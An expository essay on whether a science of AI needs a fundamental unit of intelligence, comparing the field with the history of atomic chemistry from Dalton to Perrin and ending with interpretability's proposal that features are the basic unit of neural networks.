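# Does a science of learning systems need a fundamental unit of intelligence?

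## The argument that AI needs an equivalent of the atom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and engineering of building machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program. Most of its recent progress comes from deep learning, a family of methods in which engineers fit a very large mathematical function to examples instead of writing out the rules a machine follows. Nobody yet has a general theory that explains why these methods work so well or predicts what a new system will be able to do.

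Several writers compare AI today with chemistry before chemists had the atom. Early chemists had recipes, many of them good, but no agreed account of what they were combining. On this view, AI has recipes but still lacks an equivalent of the atom, a basic object that intelligence is built from, or that researchers could use to measure it or to explain it. Those are three different things, and much of the difficulty in judging the argument comes from conflating them.

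### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple steps. In 1988 the philosopher William Bechtel described such networks as simple elements, each active to some degree at any moment, that affect one another through connections whose strengths can change. *The New Associationism* (2026) takes his description as representative, and it still fits. Researchers call these elements units or artificial neurons. This report uses "artificial neuron" to avoid confusion with the proposed fundamental unit of intelligence.

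The network's parameters are its connection strengths and some other adjustable numbers. An activation is a number that the network computes while it processes a particular input. The parameters don't change while a finished model answers a question, but the activations change with every word of the input.

Training sets the parameters. Engineers choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a language model, whose task in training is to predict the next word of a text, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. A computer works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule in its simplest form as

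$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where θ stands for all the parameters, t counts the steps, 𝓛 is the loss, ∇𝓛 is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is the size of the step. Training repeats this a very large number of times.

A scaling law is a regular relation, usually a power law, between a model's loss and its size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. If the loss were proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the number of parameters and the exponent is invented for illustration, a model ten times larger would have about 79 per cent of the original loss, and one a hundred times larger about 63 per cent. Timothy Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that such laws hold across many orders of magnitude, which lets a laboratory forecast the final loss before it pays for the training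 run. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents from first principles in realistic settings.

An experimenter can record every parameter, activation and loss value in a learning system, so Simon and colleagues say the obstacle to a theory is the system's complexity, not its opacity. The comparison with chemistry is a little odd because chemists argued about atoms they could not see, while AI researchers can see every number in the system but do not know which groupings of the numbers matter.

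### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Mature sciences have basic objects, in terms of which scientists state their laws.
2. Chemistry became a science of its own once it had such an object, the atom.
3. AI has working systems and no agreed basic object.
4. So a science of AI that stands above statistics and computation must wait for one.

This is a reconstruction. None of the writers discussed below sets it out whole, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

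Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, comes closest to making the claim about mature sciences. He writes that researchers in such sciences can often settle a question at a definite level, such as the subatomic or the cellular, and that the objects at that level have well-defined properties. Electrons have mass and spin, for example, and molecules have formulae. In AI, by contrast, he says that when a network does something surprising, it is often unclear whether to explain it by individual neurons, the interaction of layers, the course of training, the data or some mixture. Simon and colleagues identify a more specific gap, listing the formal definition of a "feature" as an open problem. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks use the term constantly, to mean roughly a property of an input that a network represents.

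The claim about chemistry has no clear source. People usually imply it with the phrase "from alchemy to chemistry" and seldom say what turned one into the other.

The closest published statement of the conclusion is *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium. Kelly holds that we must know all the elemental parts of intelligence before we can have a theory of it that predicts what will happen next. But he does not say that the resulting science would sit above statistics and computation.

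The idea of one science sitting above another has a different source, physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which Ganguli (2026) recalls in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*. Anderson argued that explaining how large-scale properties arise from many simple interacting elements is as fundamental a problem as finding the elements. Ganguli gives the wetness of water as one example of such a property. Chemistry is a higher-order science in this sense because it has its own laws, at a level above the physics that describes its parts. But the argument that AI needs its own atom has a gap, because a new level of explanation does not automatically come with a new basic object. Physicists explain wetness by the behaviour of many molecules together, and did not need to discover an atom of wetness to do so.

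Simon and colleagues make a much milder claim that is easily mistaken for the full argument. They are answering the objection that large language models are too complicated for theory built from first principles. They reply that finding the right basic objects often makes it possible to ask applied questions more sensibly, and their first example is the knowledge that all matter consists of atoms. They say "often", not always, and their second example, electromagnetism, is not a part of anything, so a basic object in their sense need not be a building block. They also don't think the science has to wait for such a discovery. They believe a theory is already emerging that deals mainly in aggregate quantities.

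Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not follow as it stands. Mature sciences may have acquired their basic objects late, as a result of maturing. The conclusion "must wait" requires the stronger claim that a science needs its basic objects before it can begin, and a list of present-day sciences and their objects is no evidence for that claim.

### The alchemy dispute

The best-known charge that AI is pre-scientific came in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). He was accepting the "test of time" award that he and Ben Recht had won at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He complained that the field kept adding tricks that worked in practice but that people understood very poorly.

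Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers have nearly always built things before understanding them: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He compared reproaching a field for this to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the founder of the theory of heat engines. LeCun also thought the attitude did harm. He wrote that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years because the networks came with no mathematical guarantees, even though they worked. In a later talk, described in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*, he called the practice engineering science, meaning the invention of new artefacts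 by any means that help, including intuition and tinkering. He contrasted it with alchemy, which he said never directly produced anything of value. That contrast may be weaker than he supposed, since Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) mentions in passing that alchemists apparently made many significant practical discoveries.

Rahimi and Recht published a clarification, *An Addendum to Alchemy*, in 2017. They wrote that they had used "alchemy" to mean a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. They were asking mainly for better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run to isolate a cause, and much less for more theory. They also acknowledged that one of their horror stories had turned out to be an ordinary software bug, in which a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. They stood by another,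 in which adding the same numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution.

The two camps differ mostly about manners and priorities. Both want understanding, and neither mentions a missing unit. The dispute therefore supports only half of one premise, that AI has working systems and little theory. LeCun's precedents are evidence against the conclusion that AI needs such a unit. Carnot and his successors built a theory of engines from heat, work and temperature well before physicists agreed that atoms exist. Windows on Theory compares cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman to alchemy, and cryptography also changed through new mathematics and methods, without anyone finding a fundamental unit.

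Nguyen has a useful objection to the label "alchemy": doctors and neuroscientists also work with incomplete theories, and nobody calls them alchemists. He thinks deep learning is different because it does not divide into clean levels of explanation and because networks learn features that people cannot readily interpret. If he is right, "alchemy" is a poor name for a fairly precise complaint about levels and parts, which again raises the question of whether the field needs a fundamental unit.

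### Three senses of "unit"

A constituent unit is a part from which larger things are built, such as a brick in a wall or the atom in chemistry.

A unit of measurement is a fixed amount of some quantity, and the things it is used to measure don't have to be made of it. For example, a carton can hold a litre of milk even though litres are not a component of milk.

A unit of analysis is the item in terms of which someone explains something. An economist may explain spending in terms of households, knowing that the members of a household can disagree about money. The household is the right unit if it makes the pattern of spending intelligible, whether or not it can be divided.

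In a second essay, *Without a theory of intelligence*, published on The Technium, Kelly separates two of these without naming them. He asks what the smallest thing that will produce intelligence is and, separately, what the metric for intelligence is. Answering one question might not answer the other. If biologists established that some small circuit was the smallest thing capable of intelligence, they would still not know how much more intelligent a chimpanzee is than a crow.

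If the argument is about constituents, the atom is a clear precedent, but the argument then amounts to the bold claim that no science can be mature until its parts are known. The theory of heat engines is a counterexample. The argument is also awkward to apply to AI, because a network's constituents, its artificial neurons and parameters, are already known and can be counted. The missing constituent would have to be of another kind, larger than a parameter and meaningful in a way that a single parameter is not, and the argument gives no reason to expect that such a thing exists.

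If "unit" means a unit of measurement, the opening premise becomes quite plausible, since it is hard to think of a mature quantitative science that measures nothing. But the atom is then no longer a precedent, because chemists could weigh things without it. The thermometer would be a better comparison. The claim about AI also changes, because researchers already measure loss, data and computation but have no agreed measure of intelligence. Nguyen cites a collection of some seventy definitions of intelligence and doubts that more effort would produce a universal one.

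If "unit" means a unit of analysis, the premise that mature sciences have one is close to a truism, because every explanation is in terms of something. AI then has too many candidates (neurons, layers, training dynamics, data) and no rule for choosing among them. Researchers can proceed without such a rule by using different units for different questions, as economists do with households, firms and nations, and seeing which explanations hold up.

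The argument is most persuasive when it equivocates between two senses of "unit". The reader accepts the first premise as a claim about units of analysis, which is easy to grant, but then takes the atom as an example of a constituent and draws a conclusion about constituents. Anyone who wants that conclusion has to defend the first premise as a claim about constituents.

### Proposals for the missing foundation

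People who agree that AI lacks foundations disagree about what is missing. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) want the field to move beyond alchemy toward chemistry. They compare its current state to that of electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, with useful devices and no theory. But they propose two principles, modeled on conservation laws in physics, not a unit like the atom.

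Poggio and Gabrieli call one of their principles sparse compositionality. It holds that the functions worth learning break down into many small steps, each with only a few inputs. For example, a hundred numbers can be added two at a time, so no step has to handle all hundred. They argue that every efficiently computable function has this form, and that deep networks succeed because the networks have it too. Their other principle, genericity, concerns why training finds a solution at all. They suppose that realistic problems contain simple signals, such as a rough linear trend, that guide training. Determining whether a long string of ones and zeros has an even number of ones is a problem without such signals, because you can't learn anything about the answer from a few digits.

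The January essay calls genericity a conjecture, but the March draft of Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, calls both principles logical inevitabilities, though its derivation of genericity assumes that the choice of coordinates should make no difference. Neither principle identifies an atom. Sparse compositionality implies that there are reusable parts without specifying which they are. One heading in the *Lectures*, "Non-uniqueness of sparse decompositions", suggests that the same function may decompose in more than one way, whereas water always decomposes into hydrogen and oxygen.

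Filip Piekniewski's April 2023 essay *The Atom of Intelligence* proposes a biological constituent. A single cell has to regulate both its own chemistry and its dealings with its surroundings, and Piekniewski takes this pair of control loops, internal and external, as the atom. In a many-celled organism, the cells' loops combine into larger loops of the same two kinds, and he finds the same pattern in nervous systems and social groups. His equivalent of the chemical bond is the ability to combine loops across scales. The proposal specifies parts and a way of joining them, and the parts certainly exist. The joining is the weak point, because Piekniewski says researchers still need a theory of how small control systems make up larger ones. He also insists that the loops in a living thing are so entangled that it makes little sense to consider one alone, which is a strange property for an atom.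 Finally, his loops are physical systems that use energy and are subject to noise, so it is not obvious that a language model contains any.

The most recent proposal comes from a company laboratory in London. *Atomic Units of X* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) defines atomic units as reusable primitives that people or machines can combine into larger structures. The researchers model them on examples such as the familiar patterns that chess masters recognise on a board, of which a master may know 50,000 or more. Such units are larger than a single word, which is too small to carry a stable concept, and smaller than a document, which is too large to reuse. The right size depends on the domain, and the researchers call it a design decision. Their "atoms" are therefore units of analysis, unlike chemical atoms, whose size chemists do not choose.

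Duggal and colleagues tested part of the idea on the records of three software projects, HBase, Hadoop and Maven. They measured how far scattered pieces of text (issue reports, comments, emails) could be grouped under a smaller number of persistent concepts, such as a numbered software issue. The two larger projects reached the target when the text was divided into paragraphs, but Maven did not. None of the three reached it when each piece was a whole message. One would expect a filing system to give results that depend on how the text is divided, so this is weak evidence for a natural unit. The researchers state that the test measures consolidation and does not show that these concepts are fully formed atomic units.

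The search for a fundamental unit may also be hopeless. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram says he doesn't expect a general science of machine learning of the traditional, mathematical sort. He bases this on computational irreducibility, the idea that for many processes there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run every step, though he allows for limited pockets where shortcuts exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of AI. They argue that things that recur usually have a reason. Fire burned in similar ways in many places, and it turned out to have a compact explanation. Intelligence recurs too, since the brains that chipped handaxes went on to design nuclear reactors. Their argument is a fair reason to expect some regularity,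 but not to expect that it will take the form of a fundamental unit. They also think that many of today's concepts will need refining or replacing.

Kelly compares current theories of intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. He thinks intelligence will prove to be a compound, as water did, with perhaps dozens or hundreds of elements such as long-term memory, spatial awareness and logical deduction. He had ChatGPT draft a periodic table of 49 elements, with families such as "Perception" and "Reasoning" in columns and the stages of a cycle of thought in rows. Kelly offers the table as a prototype and suspects that many of its entries are not really distinct. He is right to be cautious, because a language model's arrangement of existing psychological terms cannot show that those terms name real elements. Another problem is that Kelly says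 each element's identity depends on the others around it in the cycle of thought, whereas a carbon atom is carbon wherever it is.

His case for waiting ultimately rests on the history of chemistry. He writes that the theory of the atomic world needed the periodic table, and that chemists had to know all or most of the parts before they could make predictions that might fail. The historical record can show whether events happened in that order.

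## How chemistry got and used the atom

Chemistry was a quantitative science before it had a usable atom. In the 1780s, Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues were already weighing what went into a reaction and what came out. Lavoisier called a substance an element if chemists could not break it down, a rule that anyone could apply without an opinion about particles. In *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science*, Alan Chalmers argues that Lavoisier set chemistry on its modern path by turning away from speculation about atoms. A usable atom came a generation later, and the periodic table some sixty years after that.

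### Dalton's arithmetic

For most of their history, atoms were a philosophical idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* describes both Greek atomism and its seventeenth-century revival as attempts to establish by argument what matter ultimately is. John Dalton, a teacher in England who came to chemistry by studying weather and gases, gave chemists a version they could calculate with. In *A New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), he proposed that all atoms of an element have the same weight, that atoms of different elements have different weights, and that the smallest particle of a compound contains a fixed number of atoms of each element. He held that chemical change only separates and joins particles, and wrote that a chemist might as well try to annihilate a planet as a particle of hydrogen (reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements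 and Atoms*).

Carbon forms two common oxides. In modern figures, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and with 32 grams, exactly twice as much, in carbon dioxide. If oxygen comes in lumps of equal weight, the doubling makes sense, because a particle can hold one lump or two but not one and a third. Claude-Louis Berthollet, a leading French chemist, believed that such proportions vary continuously, which would give no reason for the larger amount to be exactly double. Dalton's own figures were rough. He gave carbon a weight of 5 and oxygen 7, with hydrogen as 1, but the oxygen still doubles, from 7 to 14.

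Chemists call this regularity the law of multiple proportions. In his 1903 Nobel lecture, Svante Arrhenius illustrated it with the oxides of nitrogen. The first three in his series have 0.57, 1.14 and 1.72 parts of oxygen to one of nitrogen, which are very nearly one, two and three times the same amount.

The dates suggest that Dalton had his atomic hypothesis before he noticed such ratios. According to Pier Remigio Salvi, writing in the journal *Substantia*, Dalton's first table of atomic weights appears in his notebook in September 1803, almost a year before he collected the data that supposedly inspired it. The editor of Le Moyne College's text, following two earlier historians, describes the law as a prediction that Dalton drew from his hypothesis and could test. This counts in favour of those who want a basic object early, because Dalton's guess came before the evidence and suggested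 where to look for it.

After that success, Dalton made little use of his atoms. Chalmers observes that Dalton's later volumes describe how to prepare and analyse each substance and add its atomic constitution only at the end. Paul Needham's *Has Daltonian Atomism Provided Chemistry with Any Explanations?* (2004) questions whether the atoms explained anything, since Dalton could not say why elements combine at all. Chalmers thinks it unreasonable to demand that explanation, because Dalton's assumptions do explain why elements that combine do so in constant proportions. He thinks the more serious weakness is that for decades the proportions themselves were the only evidence for chemical atoms. Physicists of the time had equally good reason to believe that light was carried by an elastic medium, the aether, which does not exist.

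### HO or H2O

Water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. To get from there to the weight of an oxygen atom, Dalton needed to know how many atoms of each element a particle of water holds, and he had no way of finding out. If n stands for the number of atoms of an element in the particle and w for the weight of one atom, all that weighing gives is

$$\frac{n_O \, w_O}{n_H \, w_H} = 8$$

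With hydrogen's atomic weight set at 1, oxygen's is 8 if water is HO and 16 if it is H2O. Dalton chose HO, following his rule that when chemists know only one compound of two elements, they should presume it has one atom of each.

Weighing more compounds can't determine which atomic weights and formulas are correct. *HO or H2O?*, a chapter of Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012), includes an exercise that shows why. If you halve the weight of one element in any consistent set of atomic weights and formulas, and double the number of its atoms in every formula, the new set fits all the same weight measurements. For example, if oxygen weighs 8 instead of 16, the modern formula for water becomes H2O2 and carbon dioxide becomes CO4.

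Nineteenth-century chemists really did use rival sets. Chang (2012), in *Water*, a lecture based on the book, lists several of them, including these three:

| Chemist | Hydrogen | Oxygen | Silver | Water | Silver oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmelin | 1 | 8 | 108 | HO | AgO |
| Dumas (1828) | 1 | 16 | 216 | H2O | AgO |
| Berzelius (1826) | 1 | 16 | 216 | H2O | AgO |

Each row gives the correct proportions by weight, 1 part of hydrogen to 8 of oxygen for water and 13.5 parts of silver to 1 of oxygen for silver oxide. Dumas and Berzelius agree here, but they gave carbon different weights, 6 and 12. All three sets of weights and formulas differ from the modern one, in which silver is 108 and silver oxide is Ag2O.

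Amedeo Avogadro proposed a solution soon after Dalton's book appeared. Two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen to give two litres of steam. Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles, which makes H2O the obvious formula. But then 100 particles of oxygen must go into 200 particles of steam, so each oxygen particle must split in half. He therefore supposed that the particles of oxygen and hydrogen gas are pairs of atoms. He was right, but most chemists thought he had assumed the pairing arbitrarily to save his theory. Many believed that opposite electrical charges hold atoms together, in which case two oxygen atoms should repel each other. It was also unclear why, if two could stick together, three or more could not.

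### Half a century without agreement

Chemists who disliked this guesswork could use equivalent weights, the amounts of different elements that combine with or replace a fixed amount of hydrogen. Eight grams of oxygen are equivalent to one gram of hydrogen whether or not atoms exist. William Wollaston spoke of equivalents, and others preferred "proportions", "portions", "parcels" or "doses". An equivalent is closer to a unit of measurement than to a constituent. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, who introduced formulas of the modern kind in 1813, recommended them partly because chemists could use them without accepting atoms. A chemist could read H2O as two portions of hydrogen to one of oxygen, whatever the size of a portion.

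Organic chemists, who study the compounds of carbon, used chemical reactions to count the atoms in a formula, which they could not do by weighing alone. Chalmers gives the example of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Its proportions by weight fit the simple formula CH2O. But chlorine can replace its hydrogen in four ways. Three of the products are acids much like the original, with chlorine in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, while the fourth behaves like a salt. CH2O has too few hydrogens to allow all four products. Doubling it gives C2H4O2, with three hydrogens of one kind and one of another, and chemists wrote C2H3O2H to mark the odd one.

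By about 1860 organic chemists had reached an almost unique set of formulas, and a synthetic chemical industry was growing up around their methods. Chalmers deliberately tells this part of the history without mentioning atoms. He argues that a chemist could consistently have believed that a compound keeps its structure however finely one divides it. He concludes that progress in organic chemistry was a precondition for experimental knowledge of atoms, not a result of it.

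The historian Alan Rocke, on whose work Chalmers draws, holds instead that practically all chemists accepted a chemical atom, often without realising it, because they treated each element as coming in indivisible units that combine in small whole numbers. The physicists' atom, with its size, shape and forces, remained controversial. Chalmers replies that chemists could use formulas without assuming that the portions of each element were indivisible. On either account, chemists shared a unit of analysis, the symbol in a formula. They could rearrange the symbols on paper and check the results in the laboratory, even though they disagreed about the atomic weight of oxygen and about whether atoms existed. August Kekulé, who worked out the ring structure of benzene, considered the existence of atoms a metaphysical question with little significance for chemistry.

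Chang distinguishes five systems of chemical practice in these decades. Some chemists only determined combining weights. Others explained reactions by electricity, worked from the volumes of gases, classified organic compounds by which parts could replace which, or tried to find the geometry of molecules. Each system had successes and failures, and agreement on the formula H2O emerged from their interaction. Chang takes this as an argument for maintaining rival systems throughout science. One can accept his history without accepting that conclusion, since chemists gained a good deal from settling on one set of weights, not least the ability to read one another's formulas.

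### Karlsruhe

In September 1860 about 140 chemists met at Karlsruhe in Germany to sort out their terms and notation. Charles-Adolphe Wurtz's *Account of the Sessions of the International Congress of Chemists in Karlsruhe*, published only in 1929, records a good deal of confusion. Kekulé complained that people mixed notations, writing water in equivalents and ammonia in atoms. A commission proposed to define a molecule as the smallest quantity of a substance that enters or leaves a reaction, and an atom as the smallest quantity contained in molecules. It described equivalents as empirical and independent of atoms and molecules. The congress discussed the wording in its second session but reached no resolution.

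Stanislao Cannizzaro wanted to determine molecular weights from the densities of gases, which supplied the second measurement that Dalton lacked. Steam is 9 times as dense as hydrogen, carbon monoxide 14 times and carbon dioxide 22 times. If equal volumes contain equal numbers of molecules, and a hydrogen molecule is two atoms weighing 2 in total, then the three molecules weigh 18, 28 and 44. Chemical analysis shows that oxygen accounts for 16, 16 and 32 of these weights. Other oxygen compounds also give 16 or a whole multiple of it, so an oxygen atom weighs 16 and water is H2O.

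Todd Whitcombe's *Cannizzaro, Stanislao* gives the usual account, in which the congress and Cannizzaro's paper were a major turning point. *HO or H2O?* gives more credit to the counting methods of organic chemistry. Chalmers points out that when Cannizzaro published in 1858, the assumption about equal volumes was still unproven, and the best evidence for his atomic weights was that organic chemists had already arrived at the same ones. That agreement is more persuasive than either method alone, because the two could easily have given different answers.

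### Mendeleev, Ostwald and Perrin

Dmitri Mendeleev attended the congress. In 1869 he arranged the 63 known elements mainly by atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred at intervals. Chemists could not have found such a pattern reliably while they disagreed about whether to double the weights. He left gaps in the table and predicted the properties of the elements that would fill them. Chemists discovered three of these elements, gallium, scandium and germanium, between 1875 and 1886. Mendeleev had predicted an atomic weight of about 72 for germanium, and the modern figure is 72.6.

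This counts against Kelly's claim that prediction had to wait until the parts were known. Mendeleev's best predictions were about undiscovered elements, and he made them before chemists had found the noble gases, a whole family of elements. Dalton had made his prediction with a much worse list of elements. His 1808 table has twenty, including lime, soda and potash, which are compounds.

The periodic table requires only relative weights, so chemists could use it without believing in atoms. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, rejected atoms in the 1890s and hoped to base the science on energy instead. Thermodynamics supported his position, since chemists could use it to calculate a great deal about reactions without assuming that particles exist. Noretta Koertge (1998), in *Chemistry, philosophical aspects of*, names him with Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem among those who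 took up such questions at the end of the century.

The evidence that changed Ostwald's mind came largely from physics. From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin studied tiny grains of resin suspended in water, which jiggle constantly under the microscope. If water molecules are knocking the grains about, a formula that Einstein had published in 1905 gives the average squared distance a grain drifts along one direction in a time t:

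$$\langle x^2 \rangle = \frac{RT}{N_A}\,\frac{t}{3\pi\eta a}$$

Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity of the water and a the radius of the grain, all of which an experimenter can measure. The remaining unknown is N_A, roughly the number of atoms in a gram of hydrogen. Perrin got values near 7 × 10²³, against a modern figure of 6.02 × 10²³. He also measured how the grains thin out with height, as air does up a mountain, and got much the same number. Chemists could then use N_A to calculate the weight of a single atom in grams. Ostwald conceded in the 1909 edition of his textbook that experimenters now had evidence that matter is grained.

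In the century after Dalton's book, chemists did much of their best work without general agreement that atoms existed. This history suggests that a science can make progress before its researchers agree on a fundamental unit, and that a shared notation and some way of counting are very useful.

### Physics came later

Chemists did not get their atom from physics, though people who compare AI with chemistry sometimes assume that physics supports chemistry and that statistics and computation will support a science of intelligence in the same way. Eighteenth-century followers of Newton had tried to explain chemical combination by forces between particles. Berthollet, who was one of them, saw that the attempt was hopeless, because any attraction a chemist measures depends on unknown arrangements of huge numbers of particles. Dalton's physics also failed. He pictured each atom inside an atmosphere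 of heat, which he took to be a fluid, but other chemists dropped this picture and kept his atomic weights. Berzelius's electrical theory of bonding ran into trouble when chemists found that chlorine, supposedly negative, could replace positive hydrogen.

An adequate explanation came only with quantum mechanics. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms, the pairing of like with like that Avogadro's contemporaries had found implausible. Heitler wrote to London that they could now eat chemistry with a spoon. Two years later the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve.

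Philosophers have discussed that "only" ever since. Koertge writes that logical empiricists, who hoped to unify the sciences, often treated chemistry as a successful case of reduction to physics. Eric Scerri writes in *Philosophy of Chemistry* that their *International Encyclopedia of Unified Science* covered many disciplines but left out chemistry because they considered it already absorbed into physics.

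Molecular shape is a difficult case for this view. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and dimethyl ether both have the formula C2H6O, so the full quantum-mechanical equation for their nine nuclei and 26 electrons is the same. Chemists get separate answers by first fixing the nuclei in the positions they know from chemistry. A defender of reduction can reply that the equation allows both shapes as long-lived arrangements, and that failure to derive them in practice does not show that deriving them is impossible in principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* describes an alternative, emergence, in which molecules obey physical laws but are something over and above their physical parts, and chemistry is partly autonomous.

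Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" (1972) accepts that everything reduces to fundamental laws, but argues that knowing those laws does not give anyone the ability to rebuild the world from them. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with nitrogen at the top. The laws treat the pyramid and its mirror image alike, and the nitrogen flips through to the other side and back some 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule favours neither shape. The laws also treat a sugar molecule made by a living thing and its mirror image alike, but the sugar stays in one form. A theorist who knew only these symmetric laws would be unlikely to guess how much of chemistry and biology depends on molecules staying in one of two mirror-image forms.

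Anderson's argument fits AI better than the comparison with Dalton. Researchers can already write down every step a neural network performs, so their position resembles Dirac's in 1929, when the basic rules were known but their consequences were too complicated to derive. However, they lack the century of higher-level laws that chemists had by then. The precedent suggests looking for such laws by experimenting on trained systems, as chemists did with reactions, without waiting for statisticians or information theorists to supply the unit. Knowing the basic rules did not end chemistry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry* describes as the largest scientific discipline, with over half a million publications a year.

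### How AI writers use the comparison

Ganguli follows Anderson in grouping the question of how intelligence emerges from unintelligent neurons with questions such as why metals conduct and why glass is both rigid and fragile. He points out that training lowers a network's loss somewhat as cooling lowers a material's energy, which lets researchers borrow mathematics from physics. His comparison does not need an atom of intelligence, because neurons and their connections already serve as the interacting elements.

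Writers on an online forum about AI risk disagreed about whether AI still counts as a science. One claimed that it was a science when researchers were trying to build a working theory of cognition, and stopped being one when they started training enormous networks. A critic replied that this was like calling aerodynamics a science until people started building aeroplanes. He thought the complaint assumed a physicist's idea of science, and that any reasonable definition that included chemistry would also have to include AI. He added that AI research is closer to physics than chemistry is, though he admitted this was based on "vibes".

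A defender of the original claim replied that researchers cannot predict or explain what particular systems do, even inelegantly, so inelegance was not the problem. He compared the field with ancient cookery and medicine. His reply is stronger than the claim it defends. Chemists in the 1850s could use their formulas to predict new compounds, even though the formulas were inelegant and chemists disagreed about what they meant. AI researchers can forecast a model's loss, but forecasting which abilities it will have is much harder. However, this difficulty gives no reason to think that finding a fundamental unit would make prediction easier.

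Another forum writer suggested that research on making AI safe needed to find its own "phlogiston" before it could find its oxygen. A reader objected that chemistry became a science through the conservation of mass and the discovery of what air contains. The suggestion has some merit, though. Chang points out that phlogiston gave a single explanation of burning, rusting and smelting, and that Joseph Priestley produced oxygen while working with the theory. A mistaken basic object can therefore be productive for a while, but its early successes don't show that it exists. The same applies to a proposed unit of intelligence that explains a few results neatly.

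### Four tests for a constituent

Chemists accepted the atom because it did four jobs, and each job gives a test for a proposed constituent of intelligence. The first test is whether the constituent stays whole in the changes under study. Iron that has rusted away can be recovered by heating the rust with charcoal. Atoms do break apart in radioactive decay, but chemical reactions leave them whole, and that was enough for chemists. Whether a constituent passes therefore depends on which changes are being studied. A methyl group, one carbon atom with three hydrogens, survives many reactions intact but breaks up in a flame.

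The same unit must also recur across systems. Oxygen has an atomic weight of 16 in water, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, so what a chemist learns from one compound applies to the others. Dalton went further and wrongly supposed that all atoms of an element are identical. Most elements are mixtures of isotopes, which are atoms of slightly different weight. The chemist Frederick Soddy, as quoted by Le Moyne College, described isotopes as having "identical outsides but different insides". Isotopes of an element react so similarly that Dalton's mistake did little harm.

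Being able to count the units is a harder requirement, and chemists argued over the formula of water for fifty years before they met it. They also succeeded in counting the four hydrogens of acetic acid, three of one kind and one of another. Two methods of counting should give the same answer, as organic chemistry and gas densities eventually did for atomic weights. Equivalents cannot be counted, because an equivalent of oxygen is a weight and there is no fact about how many of them a molecule contains. Chemists still found equivalents useful, so a candidate unit of intelligence that cannot be counted may still be a useful unit of measurement.

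The last test is whether the units combine by rules that predict the whole. A carbon atom forms four links and a hydrogen atom one, so a chain of n carbons joined by single links takes 2n + 2 hydrogens: CH4, C2H6, C3H8 and so on. Chemists who knew the early members of such a series could predict the properties of undiscovered later ones, and sometimes how to make them. The rules also cover how the atoms are arranged. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms in different arrangements, and at room temperature ethanol is a liquid while dimethyl ether is a gas.

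## Features as the fundamental unit of neural networks

The candidate with the most experiments behind it comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out how the parts of a trained network produce its behavior. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. It defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of the layer's artificial neurons, that responds to some property of the input.

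The researchers worked mainly with InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its artificial neurons respond to curves, each at a different angle. When the researchers rotated an image of a curve, one detector's response gradually faded and the detector for the next angle responded instead. They also built replacement detectors, setting the weights by hand based on their account of how the detectors work, and these behaved much like the originals.

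They made two further claims. The first was that features connect through the network's weights to form circuits, as when a car detector responds to wheels at the bottom of an image patch and windows at the top. The second was that similar features form in different networks. If that were true in the strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a few simple features, such as curve detectors, had turned up in several image networks.

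### The cell and the gene

Olah and colleagues modelled their claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. The third claim was badly wrong, but the first two survive in modern biology. Olah and colleagues wanted to state their own claims as boldly, accepting that some might be wrong.

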